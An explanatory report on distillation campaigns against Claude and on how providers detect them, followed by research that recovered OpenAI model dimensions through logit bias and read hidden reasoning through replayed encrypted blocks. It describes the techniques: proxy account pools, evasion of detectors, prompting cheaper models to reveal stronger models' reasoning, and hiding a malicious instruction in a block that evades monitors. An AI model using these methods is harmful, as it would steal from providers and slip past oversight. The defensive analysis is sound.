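According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one prompt and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts were for | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
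|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000+ | Reasoning, grading answers, censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million+ | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
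| MiniMax | 13 million+ | Coding by AI agents, use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total. It used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers against a rubric. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, which trains a new model to produce higher-scoring answers, so even very short replies from Claude can be valuable training data.

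Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say when any of the campaigns began, so it is unknown how long each took to detect. It describes its visibility into the MiniMax campaign as unprecedented, which suggests that it found the other two at a later stage.

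Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic published no account records or network addresses and didn't explain how it used metadata to identify particular people. It says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms, but it doesn't name those companies. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three accused companies had replied publicly or to journalists by the time it published its article.

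Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and used the same post to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that Anthropic may have made the disclosure partly to build a case against chip sales. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, describes online scepticism that stemmed partly from Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

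The charge of hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the campaigns took place. Anthropic's self-interest is a better reason to doubt its claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Request logs can show how many answers a company collected, but not how much those answers improved its model.

### Larger campaigns and other providers' findings

OpenAI and Google made similar accusations the same month. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its Gemini models' reasoning.

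In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table covers the five for which Anthropic gives totals. The last column shows averages calculated from its figures.

| Company | Total exchanges | Traffic with a known number of accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million, May to July | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day, 3,500+ accounts | about 860 |
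| Moonshot AI | 23 million, May to July | Almost 300,000 in 10 days, 5,380 accounts | about 6 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Not given | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 770,609 in 10 days, 273 accounts | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000+, 20 days in March and April | 400,000+ in 20 days, 1,500+ accounts | about 13 |

Alibaba's campaign was about nine times the size of the three February campaigns combined. Even so, its accounts could have passed for busy customers, because a programmer who works with an AI agent all day can send hundreds of requests. Moonshot's accounts averaged six requests a day, too few for any sensible rate limit to stop.

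Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' everyday questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some of its customers.

The remaining two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, show how hard it can be to tell who is copying a model. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services through which people used Claude. MiniMax allegedly set up such a service through a shell company. An article in Lawfare argues that logs for distillation are a by-product of a grey market that exists because Chinese customers want to use American models. If so, resellers could still collect a model's answers by recording their customers' chats, even if the provider stopped every campaign of deliberate questioning.

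These are also Anthropic's allegations. Z.ai did not immediately reply when Reuters asked it for comment in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

### Why one request looks harmless

In its February post, Anthropic gives an example of the kind of prompt it saw. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. Any consulting firm might send this, and a content filter would have no reason to flag it.

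Filters for dangerous subjects don't help much either. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a model trained on harmless coding answers may learn skills that also work for cyberattacks. Anthropic says it found in experiments that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

Hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the campaign by sending variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow ability. No single account's history would show this pattern, so the provider has to compare accounts.

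### What coordinated accounts have in common

To find mass querying, a provider's software can remove the parts of prompts that change, such as a pasted spreadsheet, and compare the remaining wording. Anthropic says Alibaba's program added a fixed instruction to every request. Once investigators knew the instruction, they could have searched for it. A more careful company can use another model to reword the repeated text. The provider's software then has to compare meanings, usually by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar content.

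Repetition is normal within a single customer's traffic. A hospital's app may send the same page of instructions 100,000 times a day, each time with a different patient's question. Identical instructions from 300 supposedly unrelated accounts are more suspicious, though the owners may all have copied them from a popular tutorial.

The provider can also sort requests by task and measure how much of a group's traffic falls into a few categories. Extractors want whatever the model does unusually well, which for Claude includes coding and using tools, but honest customers pay for the same things. Concentrated traffic is therefore weak evidence of extraction unless the requests also look like training material, such as thousands of unrelated programming exercises that don't belong to any project.

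Coordinated timing is harder to explain as innocent use. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which Anthropic interpreted as load balancing, where a program spreads work over many accounts. A provider can detect this by counting each account's requests in five-minute intervals, subtracting the usual daily pattern and looking for accounts whose remaining rises and falls match. Without the subtraction, unrelated accounts would also match, because thousands of offices start work at nine. The provider can also look for accounts that become busy just as others stop. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

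Shared payment methods and infrastructure can also link accounts, such as when several use one bank card or connect through the same server. Alibaba avoided these links with virtual cards, disposable email addresses and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from households. These disguises cost money but don't interfere with the copying, whereas disguising the wording or timing of queries can make the data less useful or slower to collect. Wording and timing may therefore remain useful for detection longer.

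A provider can learn a good deal from timing, payment and infrastructure without reading prompts, but it has to analyze their content to examine wording and topics. This analysis can expose sensitive data. Anthropic's September report describes one user's surveillance footage of a particular person in China and another user's working passwords for several companies' systems. Both users thought they were talking to Kimi and had no reason to expect Anthropic to see their data. A provider can reduce this intrusion by storing only a fingerprint of each prompt's template and letting staff read the text only after other signals look suspicious.

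### Linking accounts into a graph

To combine these signals, the provider can build a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins two accounts that have something in common. Some connections are much stronger evidence than others. Four accounts that share a bank card probably have the same operator, but 40,000 accounts that share a university's network address probably just belong to people at that university.

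One simple way to account for this is to give each shared feature the weight

$$w = \log_{10}\frac{N}{n}$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts on the service and $n$ is the number that have the feature. On a service with 10 million accounts, the shared card has a weight of 6.4 and the university address 2.4. If the provider draws a line only when the total weight is at least 6, the card is enough on its own. Two accounts at the university would also need something rarer in common, such as an unusual prompt template.

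The software then looks for groups of accounts with many links between them. It shouldn't simply follow every link to the next account, because a few accidental links can connect thousands of strangers. For example, A might share a card with B, and B might share a template and an address with C. Requiring each account to have links to several members of the group prevents most mistaken groupings.

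Finally, the provider judges the group of accounts as a single customer. Moonshot's six requests per account per day add up to about 30,000 a day. The provider can check how much of that traffic uses the same wording, when the accounts opened and whether they switch models together.

A group of accounts may still serve more than one user. Anthropic says that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The provider can identify the reseller from the graph, but needs other evidence, such as request metadata, to tell which company a request came from.

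In September Anthropic said it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time. This makes it harder for the organisation to replace lost accounts. But the copying continues while investigators map the network, and a wrong judgement affects many more customers.

### Finding 24,000 accounts among 10 million

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. (Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of accounts.) A detector that examines each account separately catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones.

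The detector flags 22,800 fraudulent accounts, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 9,976,000 innocent ones, which is 99,760. Its precision is

$$\frac{22{,}800}{22{,}800 + 99{,}760} \approx 19\%$$

If the provider banned every flagged account, about four out of five banned customers would be innocent. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise precision to about 70 per cent, but nearly 10,000 innocent customers would still lose their accounts.

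Links between accounts can help much more. Suppose the provider finds a group in which the accounts are either all fraudulent or all innocent, with the same odds as before. The symbols are those of the earlier precision formula, here with $b = 0.0024$, $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$. If the detector flags all $k$ accounts in the group and its errors are independent, the odds that the group is fraudulent are

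$$\frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{d}{f}\right)^k$$

Each flag multiplies the odds by 95. One flagged account gives the same 19 per cent probability as before, and two raise it to 96 per cent.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. A translation company might give each of its offices a separate account. The accounts would all use the same instructions and process thousands of short texts, so whatever causes a wrong flag on one account is likely to cause wrong flags on the rest. If one wrong flag raises the chance of a wrong flag on each further innocent account in the group from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, each additional flag multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

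| Linked accounts, all flagged | Chance of fraud if errors are independent | Chance of fraud if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 96% | 30% |
| 3 | 99.95% | 45% |

The provider can also count the same evidence twice. If it linked two accounts because their prompts were similar, and the detector flagged both for those prompts, the second flag adds little new evidence. A shared bank card or matching bursts of traffic would be better confirmation, because they are less likely to mislead for the same reason as the prompts.

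To find out how often this happens, the provider needs to test the detector on whole groups that it knows to be honest, such as large companies, universities and software firms with many clients. Testing single accounts chosen at random would miss the problem. Some cases will still be hard to decide. TechInformed quoted Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence in Singapore, as saying that the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry. A company that uses Claude to grade 100,000 job applications has much in common with one that uses it to grade a rival model's answers.

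This is a good reason to start with a milder measure than a ban. Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. The translation company should pass this check easily, although it may lose a day's work in the process.

### Detecting extraction from the queries

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces research on copying models through their APIs to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 copied simple models, such as decision trees, with a moderate number of queries.

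Juuti and colleagues published the detector PRADA in 2019, when the typical target was an image classifier. PRADA measures the distance between each new query and the most similar earlier one. For an ordinary user, these distances should roughly follow a bell curve, but queries from a program that generates images to explore the model tend to distort that curve.

PRADA's original method doesn't carry over well to text. When *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied it to text queries, the method flagged 51.6 per cent of ordinary users and 49.0 per cent of attackers, which is slightly worse than chance.

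Their own detector doesn't try to decide whether any individual query is suspicious. It takes a window of traffic, usually 1,500 queries, which may come from one account, a linked group or the whole service. It converts the queries into embeddings and compares them with a batch of past queries that the provider believes to be honest. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is essentially

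$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

Here $X$ is the honest batch, $Y$ is the new window, and $\bar{k}$ is the average similarity between pairs of queries. If the two sets come from the same kind of traffic, queries are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The detector needs no examples of attacks, because it sets its threshold by comparing honest batches with each other and taking a value that 95 per cent of the results fall below.

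The researchers tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attack and ordinary queries, using four published extraction methods. They mixed the two kinds of query in different proportions and adapted PRADA to the same test.

| Attack queries in the window | Windows flagged by MMD | Windows flagged by PRADA |
|---|---|---|
| None (false positives) | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% |
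| 25% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The lower percentages matter because proxy networks mix distillation with other traffic. Detection also depends on window size. In another test on five of the pairs, with 10 per cent attack queries, the detector caught 93.6 per cent of windows of 1,500 queries but only 4.8 per cent of windows of 100. One of Moonshot's accounts, at about six requests a day, would take about nine months to fill the larger window. Linking accounts makes this kind of test practical, because 27 linked accounts would fill the same window in ten days.

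Liu and colleagues also let the attacker choose queries that resembled ordinary ones. In windows with 5 per cent attack queries, this reduced detection from 84 to 70 per cent, but it lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent. This was a single test on a simple task, classifying the sentiment of short texts, and a determined company might do better.

Finding honest traffic to compare against is a bigger problem for a provider. When the researchers replaced 5 per cent of the honest batch with attack queries, the false positive rate rose to 62.7 per cent. A provider that had missed a large campaign could easily have that much attack traffic in its records.

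The 0.3 per cent false positive rate also comes from favourable conditions, because the researchers drew the honest test windows from the same collections as the honest comparison batches. A real customer may send nothing but insurance claims, which look very different from average traffic. The detector measures how unusual the traffic is and can't tell whether the sender is training a model. A provider would do better to compare a customer with others in the same business and to add the timing and account data that this detector ignores.

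*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), a broader test involving two of the same researchers, compared ten defences against extraction, mostly with 1,000 queries per attack. MMD detected an attack that generated its own templates and follow-up questions. When the attacker drew questions from existing collections, which included real people's chats, MMD largely could not distinguish the queries from ordinary traffic. This suggests that MMD would struggle to detect campaigns like Moonshot's, which forwarded real customers' questions, unless Moonshot added something recognisable to them.

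The same benchmark included methods that alter a model's answers to make them worse training material. One 2025 method, ADS, hindered one kind of attack but had little effect on two others. The benchmark also tested a way to detect afterwards whether one model had learned from another, by asking both a set of diagnostic questions, but this didn't reliably distinguish copies from unrelated models. Until such tests improve, outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's accusations by examining the Chinese companies' models.

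### Anthropic's claimed results and their cost

In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The figure refers only to Claude's reasoning, which some companies had recovered through a flaw in the API.

Anthropic's defences include a two-stage classifier for extraction attempts, usage caps and bans, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic also connects signals from many accounts and has banned tens of thousands of them, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. That would be very fast, but Anthropic can calculate detection times only for the campaigns it finds.

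The estimate of 90 to 99 per cent has the same limitation. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited it, and the measured amount of harvested data would fall whether some companies had given up or had learned to avoid detection. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new methods.

Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. If that is true, enforcement has cost it significant revenue, which makes it less likely that the effort is purely for publicity. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, to make repeated attempts expensive. Honest customers may have to pay too when the filters block their requests by mistake.

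Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If this is a share of requests, as the billing rule suggests, a customer who sends 200,000 harmless requests a day could have up to 200 of them blocked. The errors probably won't be spread evenly. A company that sells maths tutoring has to ask for step-by-step explanations, so it may trigger the filters far more often than a company that translates menus.

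## Hidden model data recovered through API features, 2024 and 2026

The distillers in the previous section mostly collected answers that Claude gives to any paying customer. Researchers have also used ordinary API features, without stolen keys or break-ins, to recover data that providers meant to keep secret. In 2024 one group recovered part of OpenAI's models from the scores that the API attached to words. In 2026 another group read the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

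### Why output scores reveal a model's dimensions

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. LLaMA, a family of models that Meta released for download, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it computes 32,000 scores each time. A model computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector, which represents the text so far. The length of this vector, called the model's hidden dimension, ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 in the LLaMA models.

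The model's last layer turns the short list into the long one by multiplying it by a matrix, a fixed table of numbers with one row for each token:

$$z = Wg$$

Here $g$ is the hidden vector, $W$ is the matrix and $z$ is the list of scores. Each prompt produces a different $g$, but $W$ stays the same.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden dimension of 2. The table shows its matrix and the scores after three prompts.

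| Word | Row of $W$ | Prompt 1, $g=(3,1)$ | Prompt 2, $g=(1,2)$ | Prompt 3, $g=(5,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| sat | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| ran | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| the | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 5 |

After prompt 1, the score for "ran" is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. An outsider sees only the three columns of scores, but can notice that the third is always twice the first minus the second. For "ran", this is 2 × 7 − 4 = 10. A fourth prompt would also produce some mixture of the first two columns, because any pair of numbers is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The five scores therefore vary in only two independent ways instead of five, so the outsider learns that the hidden dimension is 2.

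Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, state the general rule. Put the score columns of many prompts side by side in a matrix $Q$ and their hidden vectors in a matrix $H$. Then $Q = WH$, and

$$\text{rank}(Q) \le h$$

where the rank is the number of independent columns and $h$ is the hidden dimension. With enough varied prompts, the two are almost always equal. A model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 gives itself away after slightly more than 4,096 prompts.

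Computers round the scores, so the later columns are never exact mixtures of the earlier ones. The researchers therefore calculated singular values, which measure how far the columns extend in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values fall sharply to the level of rounding errors. They tested this method on six downloadable models with known dimensions, and their estimates were correct to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

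The same columns also reveal most of the information in the matrix. In the example, the outsider can use the first two score columns as a substitute for $W$ and reproduce any later column from them. The substitute uses different internal coordinates from the original, and the outsider can't tell from the scores which coordinates the model uses. Carlini and colleagues could therefore recover $W$ only up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

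### What the researchers recovered from OpenAI

No commercial API the researchers knew of returned the whole list of scores. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities, a rescaled form of the scores, for the five most likely tokens. It also offered logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the scores of up to 300 tokens, for example to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers. Each feature revealed little by itself, but the researchers could combine them to reconstruct the complete list.

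OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models that it offered on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

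OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered layer nearly matched the real one after an adjustment for the unknown coordinates. To protect the other three models, the researchers didn't recover their full layers. They later deleted the data they had.

The last layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, and say that knowing the last one has no immediate practical consequences. But the hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google kept secret. The paper was also the first to show that outsiders could recover exact internal numbers from a commercial language model.

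Employees of the affected companies helped find the flaw. Nine of the paper's fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, and Google's PaLM-2 was among the vulnerable models. The researchers found the flaw through research rather than an alert, and Finlayson and colleagues separately discovered it at about the same time. Someone else could also have found it and kept it secret, but there is no public evidence of whether anyone did.

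A provider would have had trouble spotting the activity from its billing records, because finding ada's dimension cost about a dollar, even though it took up to 2 million requests. With a rate limit of 83 requests every five minutes, one account would have needed almost 12 weeks to send 2 million requests, but somebody with 20 accounts could have finished in under five days.

The settings of each request are more revealing, because an account can recover complete lists of scores only by adjusting the scores of a large part of the vocabulary, a few tokens at a time. Few real applications would do that. A provider can count how many different tokens each account has adjusted if its logs record request settings as well as the endpoint and result. Carlini and colleagues mention detection as a possible defence, but warn that attackers have often got around similar detectors.

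### How the APIs changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers contacted them. The paper says the changes resemble the defences it proposes and make the attack harder or more expensive, but it does not specify which company chose which defence.

The simplest defense is to remove logit bias, but this would break applications that depend on it. A provider could instead let customers forbid certain tokens but not adjust token scores in any other way. This would block the attack and preserve some of the feature's uses.

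A milder option is to allow logit bias and log probabilities only in separate requests. Most customers would lose little, but the attack would still work at about ten times the cost. By that estimate, recovering the last layer of ada would cost $40 instead of $4, which is too little to deter an attacker. Recovering that of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would cost $80,000. OpenAI had already restricted a similar combination in 2023, when it stopped giving customers log probabilities for the text of their own prompts.

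Adding random noise to the scores also hinders the attack, but makes them less useful to honest customers. Limiting the number of logit-bias requests for each prompt would create a privacy problem, because the provider would have to remember everybody's prompts and compare them across accounts. The provider could also hide the model's size, without taking any feature away from customers, by adding false dimensions to the last layer. In a test, the researchers made GPT-2 Small, whose hidden dimension is 768, look like a model with a dimension of 1,024.

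### Why providers give customers encrypted reasoning

The second case concerns the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Providers usually show customers only a summary of this text, partly because it is good training material for rivals. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training a small model on approximate reconstructions of another model's reasoning, instead of on answers alone, raised its score on a mathematics test from 68.4 to 76.0 per cent.

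The model often needs its earlier reasoning in later requests. For example, when a customer's AI agent is repairing a program, the model may ask to run a test. The customer's computer runs the test and sends the result in a new request. To continue properly, the model needs its earlier reasoning about why to run the test and what it had already ruled out. The provider could store this reasoning between requests, but that takes up space and adds complexity, and some customers have zero-retention agreements.

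Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer's program as a block of text. The program returns the block with each later request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. Green (2026), in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, found that any change to a block produced an error.

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, then sent unaltered blocks back in a different conversation, and even from a different customer's account, and the APIs accepted them. He inferred that each provider probably used a single key for all its customers' blocks. Panfilov and colleagues found that blocks could also move between models. In July 2026, every Gemini model they tested could use blocks from every other. The same was true of Claude models, except that Claude Fable 5's blocks worked only with Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from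 earlier generations.

The encryption verified that a block was genuine, but not that it belonged to the customer, conversation or model in the request. This gap is much like the missing ownership check at Lovable.

Some of this flexibility was useful, because customers may start a task with an expensive model and continue with a cheaper one, and providers sometimes redirect requests to a different model. But any model that continues from a block has to read the decrypted reasoning. Providers had trained their most capable models not to disclose this reasoning, but their cheaper models were less well protected. The researchers could therefore get a cheaper model to reveal a stronger model's reasoning without obtaining an encryption key.

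### What was in the public logs

Developers often publish records of their AI agents' work so that others can study or repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues collected records of 6,708 sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, and recovered the reasoning in 315,320 blocks.

They used AI models to search this text for private information. The first model flagged 27,165 blocks, including many with placeholder passwords or harmless identifiers. A second model judged 6,950 of the flagged blocks and confirmed 1,028, so the first model's precision was about 15 per cent. The confirmed blocks were 0.3 per cent of all blocks but came from 328 sessions, or 4.9 per cent of all sessions. If the second model didn't examine the other flagged blocks, the true numbers could be higher.

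The table counts each distinct item once. Its middle column excludes sessions from benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. One benchmark gives agents an invented person's passport and payment card to use, which inflates the amount of personal information in the count.

| Kind of information | All sessions | Without benchmarks | Of these, found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
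| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| File paths, web addresses and other items | 392 | 374 | 35 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The 126 credentials were 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. All but 16 also appeared in the readable part of the log, where anyone could have copied them without using the flaw. More than a third of the 704 items were file or repository paths, which are usually much less sensitive than passwords. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data*, says thousands of private items were exposed. That figure may include duplicates, since the researchers had 2,194 items before removing them.

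The 16 hidden credentials are still a serious finding because their owners could not see them. A developer who wants to publish a session might ask the agent to remove any passwords first, and the agent may then list those passwords in its hidden reasoning. The developer checks the readable text, finds it clean and publishes the log with the list still inside an encrypted block. Panfilov and colleagues add that all 62 API keys would have remained in the blocks even if everyone had cleaned their readable text perfectly.

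The second model counted any well-formed credential as real, even one described in the text as cancelled by its owner, and also counted doubtful cases as real. Some of the 126 may no longer have worked when the researchers found them. The researchers deleted the recovered secrets after counting them. No public evidence shows that anyone else found those credentials this way and used them.

The flaw also let outsiders put text into a conversation. In a small demonstration, Panfilov and colleagues showed that a block containing a malicious instruction could affect another model's later work. Someone who resumed a shared session could run such an instruction without being able to read it, and software that monitors only the visible conversation would not detect it.

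### How far the recovered text can be trusted

A language model that copies out hidden text may shorten it, garble it or invent parts. Only the providers hold the readable original, so the researchers could not check the copies against it. They mostly compared the length of each copy with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. Providers report this number because they charge for reasoning by the token.

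The researchers gave each model 120 programming problems and compared the reported number of tokens with the length of the recovered text. In a summary for Snyk, a security company that took part in the work, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, with 82 to 89 per cent of the texts within 5 per cent of the expected length. This makes large omissions unlikely in most cases, but a text of the right length could still contain incorrect words.

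The credentials are better evidence that the recovered text is real. Of the 704 items outside the benchmarks, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the same session, and a model that was making up text would be very unlikely to produce a matching long random key. The benchmark with the invented person provides another check. Its details are public, and most of them appeared in the reasoning recovered from both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

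These checks are weakest for the 64 items that appeared only in the reasoning, because the log contains no second copy to compare them with. They also matter most, because the flaw was the only way to reach them. An individual character in one of those 16 credentials could be wrong, but the model is unlikely to have invented most of them, given that it copied the others correctly.

Raymond (2026) points out in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* that the paper doesn't show stolen reasoning is enough to build a model as good as the original.

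### Two reports and two responses

Green started investigating in May 2026 after he noticed an error message while setting up an AI agent. He reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes. By his account, OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the problem, and the scripts he then sent arrived too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in replayed blocks but might change its documentation to warn developers.

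Green called Anthropic's decision "fine", apart from its trust in developers. He hadn't managed to extract anything serious. In one test, a social security number from one conversation reappeared in a conversation on another account, but the model usually obeyed instructions to keep such data to itself. He still advised the companies to prevent replays across conversations and accounts, and invited other researchers to take the work further. (His report also covered secrets that leak through the length and timing of reasoning, which better encryption wouldn't fix.)

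Panfilov and colleagues accepted the invitation and had a working attack by early July. They told the providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face before publishing. This time every provider acknowledged the report, and the researchers found that their attacks then stopped working. Their paper appeared on 10 August. The flaw therefore stayed open for between five and about ten weeks after Green described it publicly on 29 May.

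The first report had already shown that data from one account could appear in another. Anthropic seems to have judged the report by the harm Green could demonstrate, which was slight. If the company had treated any movement of data between accounts as a fault in itself, it could have started fixing the problem in May. This is easier to see in hindsight, since bug bounty staff receive many reports of odd behaviour that never leads to anything.

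Of the three companies, only Anthropic commented on the research, according to Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*. In that article, Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said that the company was developing short-term measures, and that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys, access to its infrastructure or personal data from its systems. His statement is consistent with the paper but does not address its main point. The researchers didn't need the keys, because Anthropic's own service decrypted the blocks, and the personal data came from logs that customers had published.

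In the same article, Panfilov says that some reasoning can still be extracted and that a complete fix would require redesigning the APIs. This doesn't contradict the paper, which says only that the attacks it describes no longer work. According to Anthropic, some distillers used an API flaw to recover Claude's reasoning. If that flaw was the portable blocks, people with worse intentions had already been exploiting it.

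### What each remedy costs

The researchers propose several repairs, and customers can take a further precaution themselves.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store reasoning on the provider's servers and give the customer only a random reference number | Anyone outside the provider holding a block | More storage and a more complicated API |
| Tie each block to one account | Use of a block found in somebody else's log | Customers can't easily move work between accounts |
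| Tie each block to its place in one conversation | Reuse of a single block elsewhere | Can break edited, shortened or branched conversations |
| Tie each block to one model | A weaker model reading a stronger model's reasoning | A customer who changes models loses the earlier reasoning |
| Remove blocks before sharing a log | Future leaks from that log | Nobody can resume the session with its reasoning intact |

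Server-side storage is the most thorough of these, but it conflicts with zero-retention agreements. It also puts all the reasoning in one place, where a breach could expose it, as DeepSeek's open database exposed a large store of customers' conversations.

By contrast, a provider can tie blocks to accounts without storing anything. It includes the account's identifier in the sealed part of the block and compares it with the caller's when the block comes back. Panfilov and colleagues call this the simplest and cheapest fix. This fix wouldn't stop a rival company from extracting the reasoning that a model produced for the rival's own account.

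To tie a block to its place in a conversation, the provider can add a fingerprint of what came before. Leaving out some random values that the researchers add for security, the fingerprint in the next block is

$$t_{n+1} = H(\text{account},\ \text{conversation},\ \text{block}_n)$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes. Suppose a stranger copies the eighth block of a published session into a new conversation. The provider recalculates the fingerprint from the stranger's account and conversation, gets a different code and rejects the block.

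However, honest customers also change their conversations. Agents routinely drop or summarise old material when a session gets too long, so the block before the eighth may be missing. The researchers suggest that the provider keep a few small fingerprints of each conversation so it can still check the remaining blocks. They also propose that a provider never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary conversations, because the customer's program resends earlier blocks with every request.

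According to the Snyk summary, the providers have largely fixed the problem by tightening their checks on blocks, for example by tying each one to its conversation and model. The new checks don't protect blocks already in public logs, because those blocks lack the information the checks need. To protect them, the provider has to retire the old encryption key and reject every block made with it. This would prevent customers from resuming long tasks they had paused, so the researchers suggest a transition period in which customers can exchange old blocks for new ones after proving that the sessions are theirs.

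Removing blocks is the only precaution customers can take alone, but it doesn't affect copies others have already downloaded. Raymond advises developers who have published logs to check whether the logs could have contained keys or passwords, and to change these if necessary. Changing them works even if the provider never retires its own old key.

None of these measures can guarantee that reasoning stays secret, because the model still has to read it, and anyone who gets the model to disclose it bypasses the encryption. A provider could avoid that risk by deleting the reasoning after each answer, as some models already allow, but the model then couldn't use it in later answers.

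### Why the stronger model's endpoint looked quiet

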